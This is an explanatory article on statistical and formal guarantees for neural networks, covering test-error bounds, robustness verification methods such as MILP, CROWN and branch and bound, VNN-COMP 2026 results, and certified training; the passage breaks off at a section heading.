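# Statistical and Probabilistic Guarantees for Neural Networks and Neurosymbolic Systems

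## What a guarantee about a neural network says

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer tunes until the function fits a collection of examples. A guarantee for a network is a mathematical statement about its behaviour on inputs that nobody has tried, together with a proof that the statement is true or that it fails with at most a small stated probability. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues point out in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that accuracy and similar test metrics measure performance without proving safety, much as testing a conventional program does not prove it correct.

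A neural network on its own is a subsymbolic system, meaning that it computes with learned numbers rather than explicit rules. A hybrid (or neurosymbolic) system combines a network with explicit rules or logic. The network extracts symbols, called concepts, from the input, and the system applies the rules to them. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) gives a driving example in which one network detects a red light or a car in front, another chooses between braking and accelerating, and a rule requires braking whenever the light is red or a car is in front.

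### The network and its data

The usual small example is a classifier for handwritten digits. The standard dataset is MNIST, whose most common version has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 greyscale pixels, so the input is a list of 784 numbers, which we can scale to between 0 (black) and 1 (white).

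The network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input x by a table of weights A, adds a further list of weights b, and applies a simple non-linear function to each entry of the result. The most common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The whole layer then computes ReLU(Ax + b), in the notation of *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023). Without the non-linear function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single multiplication and addition. A network with one inner layer of 100 units and ten outputs has 784 × 100 + 100 + 100 × 10 + 10 = 79,510 weights, which is tiny by current standards.

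The last layer usually omits the ReLU and produces ten numbers, one for each digit, called logits. The digit with the largest logit is the network's answer. A further formula, softmax, turns the logits z₀, …, z₉ into positive numbers that add up to one:

softmax(z)ᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₀) + … + e^(z₉))

Nothing in the softmax formula ensures that answers with a softmax value of 0.99 are right 99% of the time. The value is just another output of the function, though it looks like a probability and people often read it as one.

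Statistical theory assumes that images and their correct labels come from a fixed but unknown probability distribution D. The training sample is a set of labelled images drawn independently from D, and training adjusts the weights to lower the error on that sample. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, writes L̂(h, S) for the average loss of a prediction rule h on a sample S, and L(h) for its expected loss on a new draw from D. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, L(h) is the probability that the network misclassifies a new digit. We can then compute L̂ by counting errors, but we cannot compute L because we have only samples from D. The difference L(h) − L̂(h, S), with S the training sample, is the generalisation gap.

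Some inputs worth worrying about almost never occur under D. The perturbation set of an image x contains the altered versions of x that a claim is meant to cover, usually every x′ within some distance ε of x. With ε = 0.1 and distance measured pixel by pixel, it contains every image that differs from x by at most a tenth of the grey scale at each of the 784 pixels. Most of these infinitely many images look like faint static over a digit, which no scanner would produce.

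### What the guarantee ranges over

Four guarantees about the same digit classifier can sound alike and still differ in their quantifier, that is, in the collection of cases over which they hold. Take one trained network and one image of a 7 (the figures are invented for illustration):

- For every image within 0.1 of this one at each pixel, the network outputs 7.
- The network misreads a digit drawn at random from D with probability at most 3.5%.
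- With probability at least 99% over the draw of the 60,000 training images, training produces a network whose error on D exceeds its training error by at most 2 points.
- An algorithm makes 10,000 copies of this image with random Gaussian noise in every pixel, and with probability at least 99.9% over that noise it is correct in concluding that the network outputs 7 on at least 98% of all such copies.

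None of these implies any of the others. A network that outputs 7 for every image satisfies the claims about the region and the noisy copies. A training procedure that always produced this network would have almost no generalisation gap, since the error is about 90% on both the training data and everything else. A second network could output the right digit on its training images and on everything within 0.1 of them, and a wrong digit everywhere else. If the 7 is a training image, the claim about the region is true and the training error is zero, but the error on D is close to 100%.

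Conversely, a network could read every digit that D produces correctly and still change its answer on an image altered by 0.1 or by noise, because D gives such images practically no weight. (Deliberately chosen alterations of this kind are known as adversarial examples.) The claim about noise allows the network to give another answer on up to 2% of the noisy copies, and those may include the altered images that matter. The claim about the region does not cover the noise either, because Gaussian noise of any substantial size almost always moves at least one of the 784 pixels by more than 0.1. It would cover noise that was confined to the region.

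A guarantee about one trained network differs from a guarantee about how training will turn out across random draws of the training data. A training procedure can produce one excellent network and still fail on most draws. *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (2024) therefore separates the question of how good a learning algorithm is at training sets of size n from the question of how good one particular fitted model is. The fitted model is easy to evaluate with enough held-out data. Evaluating the algorithm is harder. If one can only run it and observe the results, any test of its performance is fundamentally limited unless the available data are many times larger than n.

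A claim about every input in a region requires a proof, and a program that searches for such proofs is called a verifier. A proof that the network's answer stays the same throughout a perturbation set is called a certificate. In the example of the 7, let f(x′) be the logit for 7 minus the largest of the other nine logits. The network outputs 7 throughout the region exactly when f stays above zero there. Finding the true minimum of f is hard, but *Fast and Complete* (2020) observes that a proven lower bound on f over the region is enough if it is positive, and most practical methods rely on this. If the true minimum is 0.5, a verifier that computes a lower bound of 0.2 has proved the claim, while one that computes −0.2 has not, even though the claim is true.

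Both of those verifiers are sound, meaning that everything they declare proved is true. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it settles every case. In the formal definition in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024), a sound algorithm returns only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, and a complete one returns a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. The verifier that stopped at −0.2 is incomplete. According to Dolcetti and colleagues, incomplete methods scale better than complete ones and never miss a violation, but they may raise false alarms.

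A method that works from random samples cannot be sound in this sense, because the sample may be unrepresentative. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* calls such methods "probably sound". Their guarantees come with a confidence parameter, written δ or α, which caps the probability, over the random draw of data or samples, that the guarantee fails. Such guarantees can still be general. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) defines a generalisation bound so that, for every distribution D, every sample size and every δ between 0 and 1, it must hold with probability at least 1 − δ over the random sample. The bound therefore applies even when D is unknown.

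### The held-out test bound

The simplest statistical guarantee turns a test score into an upper limit on L(h). Its proof starts, in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), by fixing the classifier before looking at the test data. Once the network is fixed, each test image is a toss of the same biased coin: it yields Zᵢ = 1 if the network misreads the image and Zᵢ = 0 if not, and the mean of every Zᵢ is L, the unknown true error. The observed error L̂ is the average of n such tosses. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far below its mean such an average is likely to fall:

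P(L − L̂ ≥ t) ≤ e^(−2nt²)

Seldin's proof takes four steps. For any λ > 0, the event L − L̂ ≥ t is the same as the event that e^(λΣ(L − Zᵢ)) is at least e^(λnt). Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity reaches a value c with probability at most its mean divided by c) then bounds the probability by the mean of the first expression divided by the second. Because the draws are independent, the mean of the product over all test images is the product of the n separate means, and a lemma of Hoeffding's caps each of these at e^(λ²/8). That leaves e^(nλ²/8 − λnt), which is smallest at λ = 4t, where it equals e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

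L ≤ L̂ + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Suppose that a network misclassifies 200 of 10,000 independent test images, an observed error of 2%, and take δ = 0.01. The margin is √(ln(100)/20,000) ≈ 0.015, or about 1.5 percentage points, so with 99% confidence the true error is at most about 3.5%. The margin depends only on δ and the number of test images, so it would be the same for a network of any size or for a lookup table.

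The 99% describes the random draw of the test set. Of all the test sets that D might have produced, at most 1% would understate the error by more than the margin, and someone who has one of those cannot tell. Seldin warns that the 99% is easily misread as the probability that this network's true error is below 3.5%. The true error is a fixed number, so it has no probability attached to it.

Raising the confidence by reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 widens the margin only from 1.5 to 2.1 points, whereas halving the margin takes four times as many images. Hoeffding's inequality is also rather loose at low error rates, since it uses only the fact that each loss lies between 0 and 1. Seldin gives a tighter inequality based on relative entropy (a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another), which puts the limit at about 2.5% for the same 200 errors. Ruling out rare failures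 takes many tests under any method. A network with true error p passes n independent tests without a mistake with probability at most e^(−pn). Concluding at δ = 0.01 that p is below one in a million therefore requires about 4.6 million test images and no errors.

### Where the assumptions give way

The bound assumes that the test images are drawn independently from the same distribution as the inputs the network will later receive, and that they were not used to choose the network. MNIST is a good dataset for checking these assumptions because Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, traced its digits to the people who wrote them.

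The older collection behind MNIST had a training set written by Census Bureau employees and a much harder test set written by high school students. An error bound computed on held-out digits from the training collection would have applied only to digits written by employees. MNIST mixes the two groups in both its training and test sets, which removes the mismatch within the benchmark, but a bound computed on MNIST still doesn't cover digits from other sources.

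Test examples can be less independent than they appear. Yadav and Bottou found that 4,999 of the 10,000 test images came from 48 writers. A hundred digits from one writer are not a hundred independent pieces of evidence about how a system will perform on new writers, so an n of 10,000 overstates what the test set can show. The effect may be small here, since those images are very clean and contribute little to the total test error. Cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and tests on each part a model trained on the rest, has a related problem. The training sets overlap, so Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, cautions against using the resulting scores in such bounds as though they were independent observations.

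The assumption that people break most often is that the test set is fresh. Seldin's example is a researcher who tests a nearest-neighbour classifier, dislikes the result, trains a neural network, finds that it does better on the same test set, and reports that score. The score is now biased, whatever the name of the data set, because it decided which model to report. For M candidates fixed in advance there is a correction. Allow each of them a failure probability of δ/M, add these up, and with probability at least 1 − δ every candidate h satisfies

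L(h) ≤ L̂(h, S) + √(ln(M/δ) / 2n)

The margin depends on M only through its logarithm. In the illustration above, choosing the best of a million candidates would double the margin to about 3 points. But researchers seldom fix their candidates in advance. They look at one result and design the next model accordingly. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) describes critics who argue that whole fields may overfit to their benchmarks in this way.

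Reuse of the MNIST test set seems to have done little harm. The original test set had 60,000 images, but only 10,000 were distributed. Yadav and Bottou reconstructed the other 50,000. After some 25 years of reuse, a small convolutional network of 1990s design had an error of 0.82% on the official test set and 1.08% on the reconstructed images, a difference well inside the Hoeffding margin. Yadav and Bottou also explain why rankings of models stay reliable longer than the error rates themselves. For a classifier with 200 errors in 10,000, the 95% interval widens to 2% ± 0.5% after only 50 experiments, which is too wide to separate it from a classifier with 170 errors. Comparing the two image by image is far more sensitive. If 40 images are misclassified only by the first and 10 only by the second, the conclusion that the first is worse still holds when it is one of up to 4,545 such comparisons.

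The correction for M candidates could in principle apply to the training data as well, if every function that training might have produced counts as a candidate. Seldin gives an example with too many candidates for the bound to be useful. The task is to predict from a student's number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. There are 2n students and n observations, and the candidates are all 2^(2n) possible assignments. Some candidate always fits the observations perfectly, but its expected error is at least 25% because it can only guess for students outside the observations. The margin is more than √(ln 2), or about 0.83, so the theorem's upper limit on the error is above 83%, while tossing a coin gives an error of 50%. Such a bound is called vacuous because it is true but does not rule out an error as high as that of guessing.

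## Proving that no input in a region changes the answer

A classifier is locally robust at an input x₀, with radius ε, if it gives every input within distance ε of x₀ the same answer as x₀. The earlier claim about every image within 0.1 of a 7 is an example. Local robustness doesn't require the answer to be correct. A network that classifies every image in that region as a 1 is as robust there as one that classifies them all as a 7, so verification usually starts from images that the network classifies correctly.

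For an image of a 7, the logit for 7 must stay above the other nine throughout the perturbation set, and a verifier can check the nine comparisons separately. The two logits in each comparison are weighted sums of the same inner layer's outputs, so their difference is also a weighted sum of those outputs, and the verifier can build the subtraction into the last layer. Each comparison then becomes a network with a single output y, and the verifier must show that the minimum of y over the input region is positive. Any input in the region for which y is zero or less is a counterexample.

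A network with two inputs and two ReLU units is enough to show how the main methods work and where they differ:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = 3.5 − h₁ − h₂

Both inputs range over [−1, 1], and the task is to prove that y stays positive. The true minimum of y is 1.5, which occurs at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, among other points.

### Exact encodings

A ReLU unit is linear on each side of zero, so the only thing that makes the minimisation hard is that we don't know which side each unit is on. Let s be the sum that enters a unit, h = ReLU(s) its output, and suppose we know that s lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Add a variable a that can only be 0 or 1, and require

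h ≥ 0, h ≥ s, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ s − l·(1 − a)

If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force h = s, and h ≥ 0 then requires s ≥ 0. If a = 0, the first and third force h = 0, and h ≥ s then requires s ≤ 0. The four constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly. In the example, both sums lie between −2 and 2, so the constraints for the first unit include h₁ ≤ 2a₁ and h₁ ≤ x₁ + x₂ + 2(1 − a₁). Minimising y under all these constraints is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), and general-purpose solvers for MILPs have existed for decades. The minimum here is 1.5.

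A unit is called stable if its sum cannot change sign within the region. It needs no variable a, because it is either always off or always passes its input on unchanged. The number of unstable units affects the running time much more than the number of weights does, which is one reason a large network can be easy to verify in a small region.

Another approach to the same problem uses a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which combines a search over logical alternatives with a procedure for a mathematical theory, here linear arithmetic. The solver takes the network's equations and the condition y ≤ 0 and looks for values that satisfy them all. Any such values are a counterexample, and if the solver shows that none exist, the network is verified. Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced Reluplex in 2017, adapting the simplex algorithm for linear programs to this task. Reluplex lets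 values s and h temporarily violate h = ReLU(s), repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two linear cases only when repairs to that unit keep failing.

Reluplex became known for verifying the networks of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the benchmark based on these networks. It has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units in six layers. Five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, and the smallest of five outputs determines the advisory. Four safety properties apply to all 45 networks and six more apply to a single network each, which makes 186 problems. The properties cover whole regions of flight states, so local robustness is only a special case of what the method can check. The original runs took from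 seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved that the property held in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47.

### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete by rewriting 3-SAT, a known hard problem, as a question about a network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false for a list of variables satisfies every clause of a formula, where a clause looks like "p, or not q, or r".

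Each logical variable is represented by an input xᵢ, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause above, the sum t = x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₃ counts how many of the three parts are true, and ReLU(1 − t) equals 1 if none is and 0 otherwise. The output y₁ is 1 minus the sum of these ReLU terms over all clauses, so it equals 1 exactly when the inputs satisfy the whole formula.

A verifier's inputs may take any value between 0 and 1, so the construction must also rule out fractional values. Setting every variable to ½ gives t = 1.5 in every clause, which would make y₁ equal 1 even for an unsatisfiable formula. Two more units per variable fix this by computing ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. Let y₂ be the sum of these terms. The formula is satisfiable if and only if some input in the region gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. A program that could always determine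 quickly whether such an input exists could also solve 3-SAT quickly, and hardly anyone expects such a program to exist.

For v variables and c clauses, this takes one inner layer of c + 2v units, the same number as in a benchmark that Edoardo Manino contributed to the competition. He generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas and turned them into networks, so the right answers are known in advance and a wrong answer from a verifier reveals a bug.

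NP-completeness also implies that counterexamples are easy to check. Once we fix which units are on and which are off, the network becomes linear, and a linear program can determine whether a counterexample with that pattern exists. Proving that there is no counterexample appears to be harder, since nobody knows a short certificate that works in all cases. Checking every pattern is impractical because 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ of them, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. But NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and networks produced by ordinary training are not built to encode hard logic problems. For those networks, approximations that take little compute can often determine whether a counterexample exists.

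### Bounds that cost little

Interval bound propagation computes a range for every value in the network, one layer at a time. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints m and half-widths r, the layer's weighted sums have midpoints Am + b and half-widths |A|r, where A is the weight matrix, b is the bias vector, and |A| contains the absolute values of the weights. Applying the ReLU to both ends of each range gives the layer's output ranges. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

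In the example, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both range over [−2, 2], so h₁ and h₂ range over [0, 2], and y is at least 3.5 − 2 − 2 = −0.5. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that the answer stays the same. It is loose because h₁ reaches 2 only at x₂ = 1 and h₂ only at x₂ = −1, but interval arithmetic allows both at once. Intervals don't record how the values in a layer depend on each other, and in a deep network the resulting looseness usually accumulates until the final range is too wide to be useful.

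Linear bounds keep part of that information. Go back to the MILP constraints and let a be any number between 0 and 1. The two upper limits on h then meet at a = (s − l)/(u − l), and what remains is

h ≥ 0, h ≥ s, h ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l)

On a graph of h against s, these three lines enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), and the ReLU itself forms two of its sides. A linear program over such triangles gives a sound lower bound on y, but solving one for every unit of a large network is slow. CROWN (2018) is faster because it keeps only one line below each ReLU and one above it. It works backwards from the output, replacing each unit with one of its two lines, until the bound depends only on the inputs. It uses the lower line for units with a positive coefficient and the upper line for units with a negative one.

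Both units in the example enter y with a minus sign. With l = −2 and u = 2 the upper line is h ≤ s/2 + 1, so

y ≥ 3.5 − ((x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1) − ((x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1) = 1.5 − x₁ ≥ 0.5

This proves that y is positive. The two x₂ terms cancel, which the interval bounds could not capture. The bound is still 1 below the true minimum, because at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 both units output 1 but their upper lines equal 1.5.

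For the lower line there is a choice, since any line h ≥ αs with α between 0 and 1 lies below the ReLU. The α-CROWN method, which *Fast and Complete* introduced, treats these slopes as adjustable numbers and improves the bound by gradient ascent, in much the way that training adjusts weights. It can stop at any point, because every choice of slopes gives a true bound. (In the example there is nothing to adjust, since only upper lines come into play.)

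Zonotopes are a third way of carrying a region through a network, and several of the leading tools use them. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) defines a zonotope as the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding fixed vectors, called generators, each multiplied by its own coefficient between −1 and 1. A linear layer turns a zonotope into another zonotope exactly, while an unstable ReLU adds one new generator to cover the bend. In the example, this gives y = 2.5 − β₁ − β₃/2 − β₄/2, where β₁ and β₂ stand for the inputs and β₃ and β₄ for the two bends. The minimum is again 0.5. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), Gehr and colleagues brought zonotopes to neural networks in 2018. The same textbook notes that implementations try to limit the number of generators, which otherwise grows with every layer and slows the method down.

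### Branch and bound

When a cheap bound fails, a verifier can cut the problem into parts and try again on each. Change the constant in the example from 3.5 to 2.5. The true minimum is now 0.5, so the claim still holds, but intervals give −1.5 and the linear bound gives −0.5. Split on the first unit:

- If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the unit is off and h₁ = 0. The linear bound is 2.5 − (x₁ − x₂)/2 − 1, which is at least 0.5. This part is finished.
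- If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, then h₁ = x₁ + x₂ exactly, but h₂ still needs its upper line, and the bound stays at −0.5.

Only the unfinished part needs another split, this time on the second unit. With both units on, y = 2.5 − 2x₁ ≥ 0.5. With the second unit off, y = 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.5. The proof therefore takes three cases instead of the four needed for full enumeration. In the original problem with 3.5, the same splits raise the lower bound from 0.5 to the exact minimum of 1.5. Avoiding one case matters little with two units, but with hundreds of unstable units the method is usable only because most branches are resolved long before every unit has been fixed.

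A finite ReLU network has finitely many on/off patterns, so a verifier that keeps splitting and solves the remaining linear problems exactly will eventually settle every case. This makes it complete in the sense defined earlier, though it may take too long to be practical.

A split also adds a constraint, such as x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, which the bounds should use. Suppose a branch requires s ≤ 0. For any number β ≥ 0, the minimum of y on that branch is at least the minimum of y + βs over the whole region, because βs is never positive on the branch. β-CROWN uses this fact to include split constraints in the backward pass, and it searches for a good β along with the slopes α. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines α-CROWN and β-CROWN. Ladner and colleagues report that it also adds cutting planes (extra linear constraints that exclude impossible combinations), runs thousands of small operations in parallel on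 a graphics processor, and switches to a MILP solver on smaller networks.

A verifier can also split the input ranges. In the original example, splitting the range of x₂ at zero is enough for interval bounds to prove the property. When x₂ ≥ 0, h₁ is at most 2 and h₂ is at most 1, so y is at least 0.5. By symmetry, the same bound on y holds for the other half. Input splitting works well for ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs. But a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and splitting each range once would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces, so most verifiers split on units for images.

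How hard a network is to verify depends partly on how its function is written. A competition benchmark by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen takes a network and a property and produces a second network that computes the same function but takes longer to verify, because some stable units have been made unstable. A simple way to do this (the illustration is not theirs) is to take a unit that always passes on its input s, pick a number m inside the range of s, and write s as ReLU(s − m) − ReLU(m − s) + m. This replaces the stable unit with two unstable ones without changing the function.

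Memory is also a limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, point out that standard implementations of these bounds must hold the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds on a single graphics processor. A full table of coefficients between two neighbouring layers of 100,000 units each has 10¹⁰ entries, which take up 40 GB at four bytes per entry. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread the verifier over several processors, using methods that companies use to train large models.

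### What verifiers can do in 2026

The best public measure of the field is VNN-COMP, a competition held yearly since 2020. Each benchmark is a set of related instances, and each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run all the tools themselves on rented machines of equal cost. A tool gains 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets 0 for no answer, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The points on each benchmark are then rescaled so that the best tool gets 100, which keeps a benchmark with a thousand instances from outweighing one with twelve.

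Because of the penalty, a few wrong answers can outweigh many correct ones. The tool SobolBox searches for counterexamples by sampling and declares a property proved if the outputs it has found satisfy it, an inference that its developer calls unsound. On a benchmark of image generators, it gave 19 correct answers and 2 wrong ones, which left it with −110 points and a score of zero.

The main track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 instances. Ladner and colleagues ranked thirteen tools, and these were the first four, together with a deliberately simple one that came ninth:

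| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples | Share of instances settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 78% |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 46% |

α,β-CROWN had also come first the year before. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked it first of seven tools, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT.

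Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, the newcomer, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running mostly on the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning that the AI wrote the program to their instructions. Most of its methods come from the literature: interval and linear bounds, zonotopes, MILP, and slopes tuned as in α-CROWN. Its developers describe the branch-and-bound part as "maybe new". Vibecheck finished nine places above nnenum, an older verifier from the same group. Bak is also one of the competition's organisers, though the scripts and results are public. None of Vibecheck's answers counted as wrong, which is good evidence about these benchmarks but can't show that a program of this kind is sound in general.

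SuperSimple is a useful baseline. It first searches for a counterexample by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that lowers y and moves it back into the region if it leaves. If that fails, it tries CROWN and α-CROWN once, without splitting. This settled 149 of 150 instances on a benchmark of malware classifiers, so that benchmark no longer separates good tools from mediocre ones. On image classifiers for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, it found 33 counterexamples and proved no properties, while α,β-CROWN found the same number and proved 127 properties. This comparison slightly favors branch and bound, because the designers of the CIFAR-100 benchmark had removed every instance that plain CROWN could prove.

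A share of 94% says as much about the choice of instances as about the tools. Nearly a third of the 3,373 come from one benchmark of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 weights. The results of α,β-CROWN on a few other benchmarks give a better idea of the range:

| Task of the network | Weights | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
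| Small image sets, fully connected | 0.6–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Objects seen by a moving camera | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Image generation with a distance check | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |

Most of the properties in the second row are false, so the results there reflect networks that are not robust rather than a failure of the tool. The camera benchmark looks almost solved, but only for camera movements on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. The networks in the last row are large, but their regions have only five dimensions, and splitting a five-dimensional box takes little computation.

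The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million weights. It contributed just 18 instances, some of which let only one pixel vary. On a benchmark of much smaller networks, trained to make certification possible, α,β-CROWN did not resolve 22 of 60 instances. The number of weights by itself is therefore a poor guide to what a verifier can handle. The number of inputs that may vary, the size of the region and the number of units it leaves unstable seem to matter at least as much.

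### Transformers and language models

Language models are transformers, which remain nonlinear even when every ReLU is fixed as on or off, because of their central operation, attention. Attention computes a score for each pair of tokens (words or pieces of words) by multiplying two quantities that both depend on the input. It then passes the scores through a softmax and multiplies the result by a third quantity that also depends on the input.

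Linear bounds still exist for these operations. If p ≥ a and q ≥ c, then (p − a)(q − c) cannot be negative, so pq ≥ cp + aq − ac. But the bounds can be loose, and a transformer chains many such products together. For example, when p and q are between −1 and 1, this bound gives only pq ≥ −1 at p = q = 0, where the product is 0. The matching bound from the upper ends of the two ranges also gives −1 at that point.

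The transformers in the competition are therefore very small. Its vision transformer benchmark has two models, one with two layers and one with three, and neither has more than 76,000 weights. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 124 million, about 1,600 times as many as the larger of the two. The benchmark's designers used fewer layers and attention heads and replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with a simpler one. The models classify about 60% of small colour images correctly, and the task is to prove that they are robust when each colour value may change by up to 1/255, a single step on the usual scale.

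The benchmark of sentence classifiers avoids the problem by verifying a small network that classifies a language model's output. The language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark reduces to 30. The small network, which has one inner layer of 128 units, then decides, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The property to prove is that this network gives the right answer everywhere in a box around the lists for several rewordings of one sentence. A proof does not cover the language model, and a new rewording might produce a list outside the box.

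Text also makes it harder to define the region. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that a verifier that can only run the model and look at its answers would, in the worst case, have to try every sequence in the set it is checking. A practical method therefore needs a set with some structure. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) encloses the points that represent the synonyms of each word in a sentence in the smallest convex region that contains them all. Together, these regions cover every combination of synonyms, along with infinitely many points that correspond to no word.

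Current verifiers do not scale to all of GPT-2, so Ladner and Althoff worked on one layer at a time instead of carrying this set through the whole model. At each layer, they built a new region from the values that altered sentences produce there. Researchers often study a language model by replacing one of its layers with a simpler stand-in whose units are easier to interpret. Ladner and Althoff proved limits on how far the stand-in can depart from the real layer, which is a more modest result than verifying the model's answers. For the first layer, the difference stayed below 1 in every coordinate in the typical case. The difference grew in later layers, and loose bounds cannot fully explain this because deliberate attacks also found larger differences there.

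*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes further in one respect by certifying the next token for the whole of the small GPT-2. Near a given input, the method replaces the model with a linear approximation plus a remainder, in the form of a zonotope. Computing this for all 50,257 possible next tokens is intractable, so the method covers a limited number of candidates. The result is a proof only if the remainder covers all of the linear approximation's error, and the method appears to set its safety margin by comparison with sampled inputs. If so, the result is closer to a careful estimate than to the certificates that α,β-CROWN produces. NeuralSAT's developers are working on the same problem. Ladner and colleagues list a September 2026 paper of theirs on ZonoGPT, which is, according to its title, a step towards verifying large GPT models.

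Even with faster verifiers, proofs would often fail because the properties are false. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing a single word of a sentence with a synonym changes GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21% of cases. Some of those changes may be reasonable, since synonyms rarely mean quite the same thing. For the rest, a sound verifier can at most find the counterexample.

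## Networks trained or built to be easy to certify

Verifiers work on finished networks, and ordinary training does nothing to make them easier to verify. Many ordinarily trained networks change their answer within very small input regions, so they have no robustness there to certify. Adversarial training largely fixes this by searching each region, at every training step, for an input that raises the loss and training the network on it. The resulting networks withstand attacks but remain hard to certify. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the gap on ImageNet. One adversarially trained network was 57.70% accurate under attack at ε = 4/255. The best certified accuracy at the time (the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and that have a certificate) was 9.54%, at only ε = 1/255 and on downscaled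 images.

Interval arithmetic illustrates why the bounds fail. It is exact for one layer of weighted sums but generally not for two in a row. Suppose two successive layers have weights A₁ and A₂, with no ReLUs, and the input ranges have half-widths r. The true half-widths of the output ranges are |A₂A₁|r, while intervals give |A₂||A₁|r. If every layer has n units and the weights have similar sizes and random signs, an entry of A₂A₁ is a sum of n terms that mostly cancel, so its size grows roughly like √n. The matching entry of |A₂||A₁| grows like n. By this rough estimate, each further layer of 100 units makes the ranges another ten times too wide. If all the weights had the same sign, nothing would cancel and the intervals would be exact. The looseness of a bound therefore depends on the weights, which training can change.

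### Training on the bound

Certified training replaces the usual loss with an upper bound on the loss anywhere in the perturbation set. If the output of the two-unit network from the previous section, y = 3.5 − h₁ − h₂, is the correct logit minus the only other one, the usual cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−y)). This loss is 0.03 at the centre of the region, where y = 3.5, and 0.20 at the worst input, where y = 1.5. Because the loss falls as y rises, the interval bound y ≥ −0.5 guarantees a loss of at most 0.97 throughout the region. Training adjusts the weights to lower this bound, called the interval bound propagation (IBP) loss. The region usually starts at radius zero and grows to the full ε during training, which keeps the process stable.

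Pure IBP training produces networks that even a verifier using little compute can certify, but they are not very accurate. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, De Palma and colleagues list a standard accuracy of 68.06% and a certified accuracy of 56.18% for pure IBP at ε = 2/255. One likely reason for the low accuracy is that the optimiser can lower the IBP loss either by making the network more robust or by avoiding weights that cancel, and the latter limits the functions the network can compute.

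### Why a tighter bound can train a worse network

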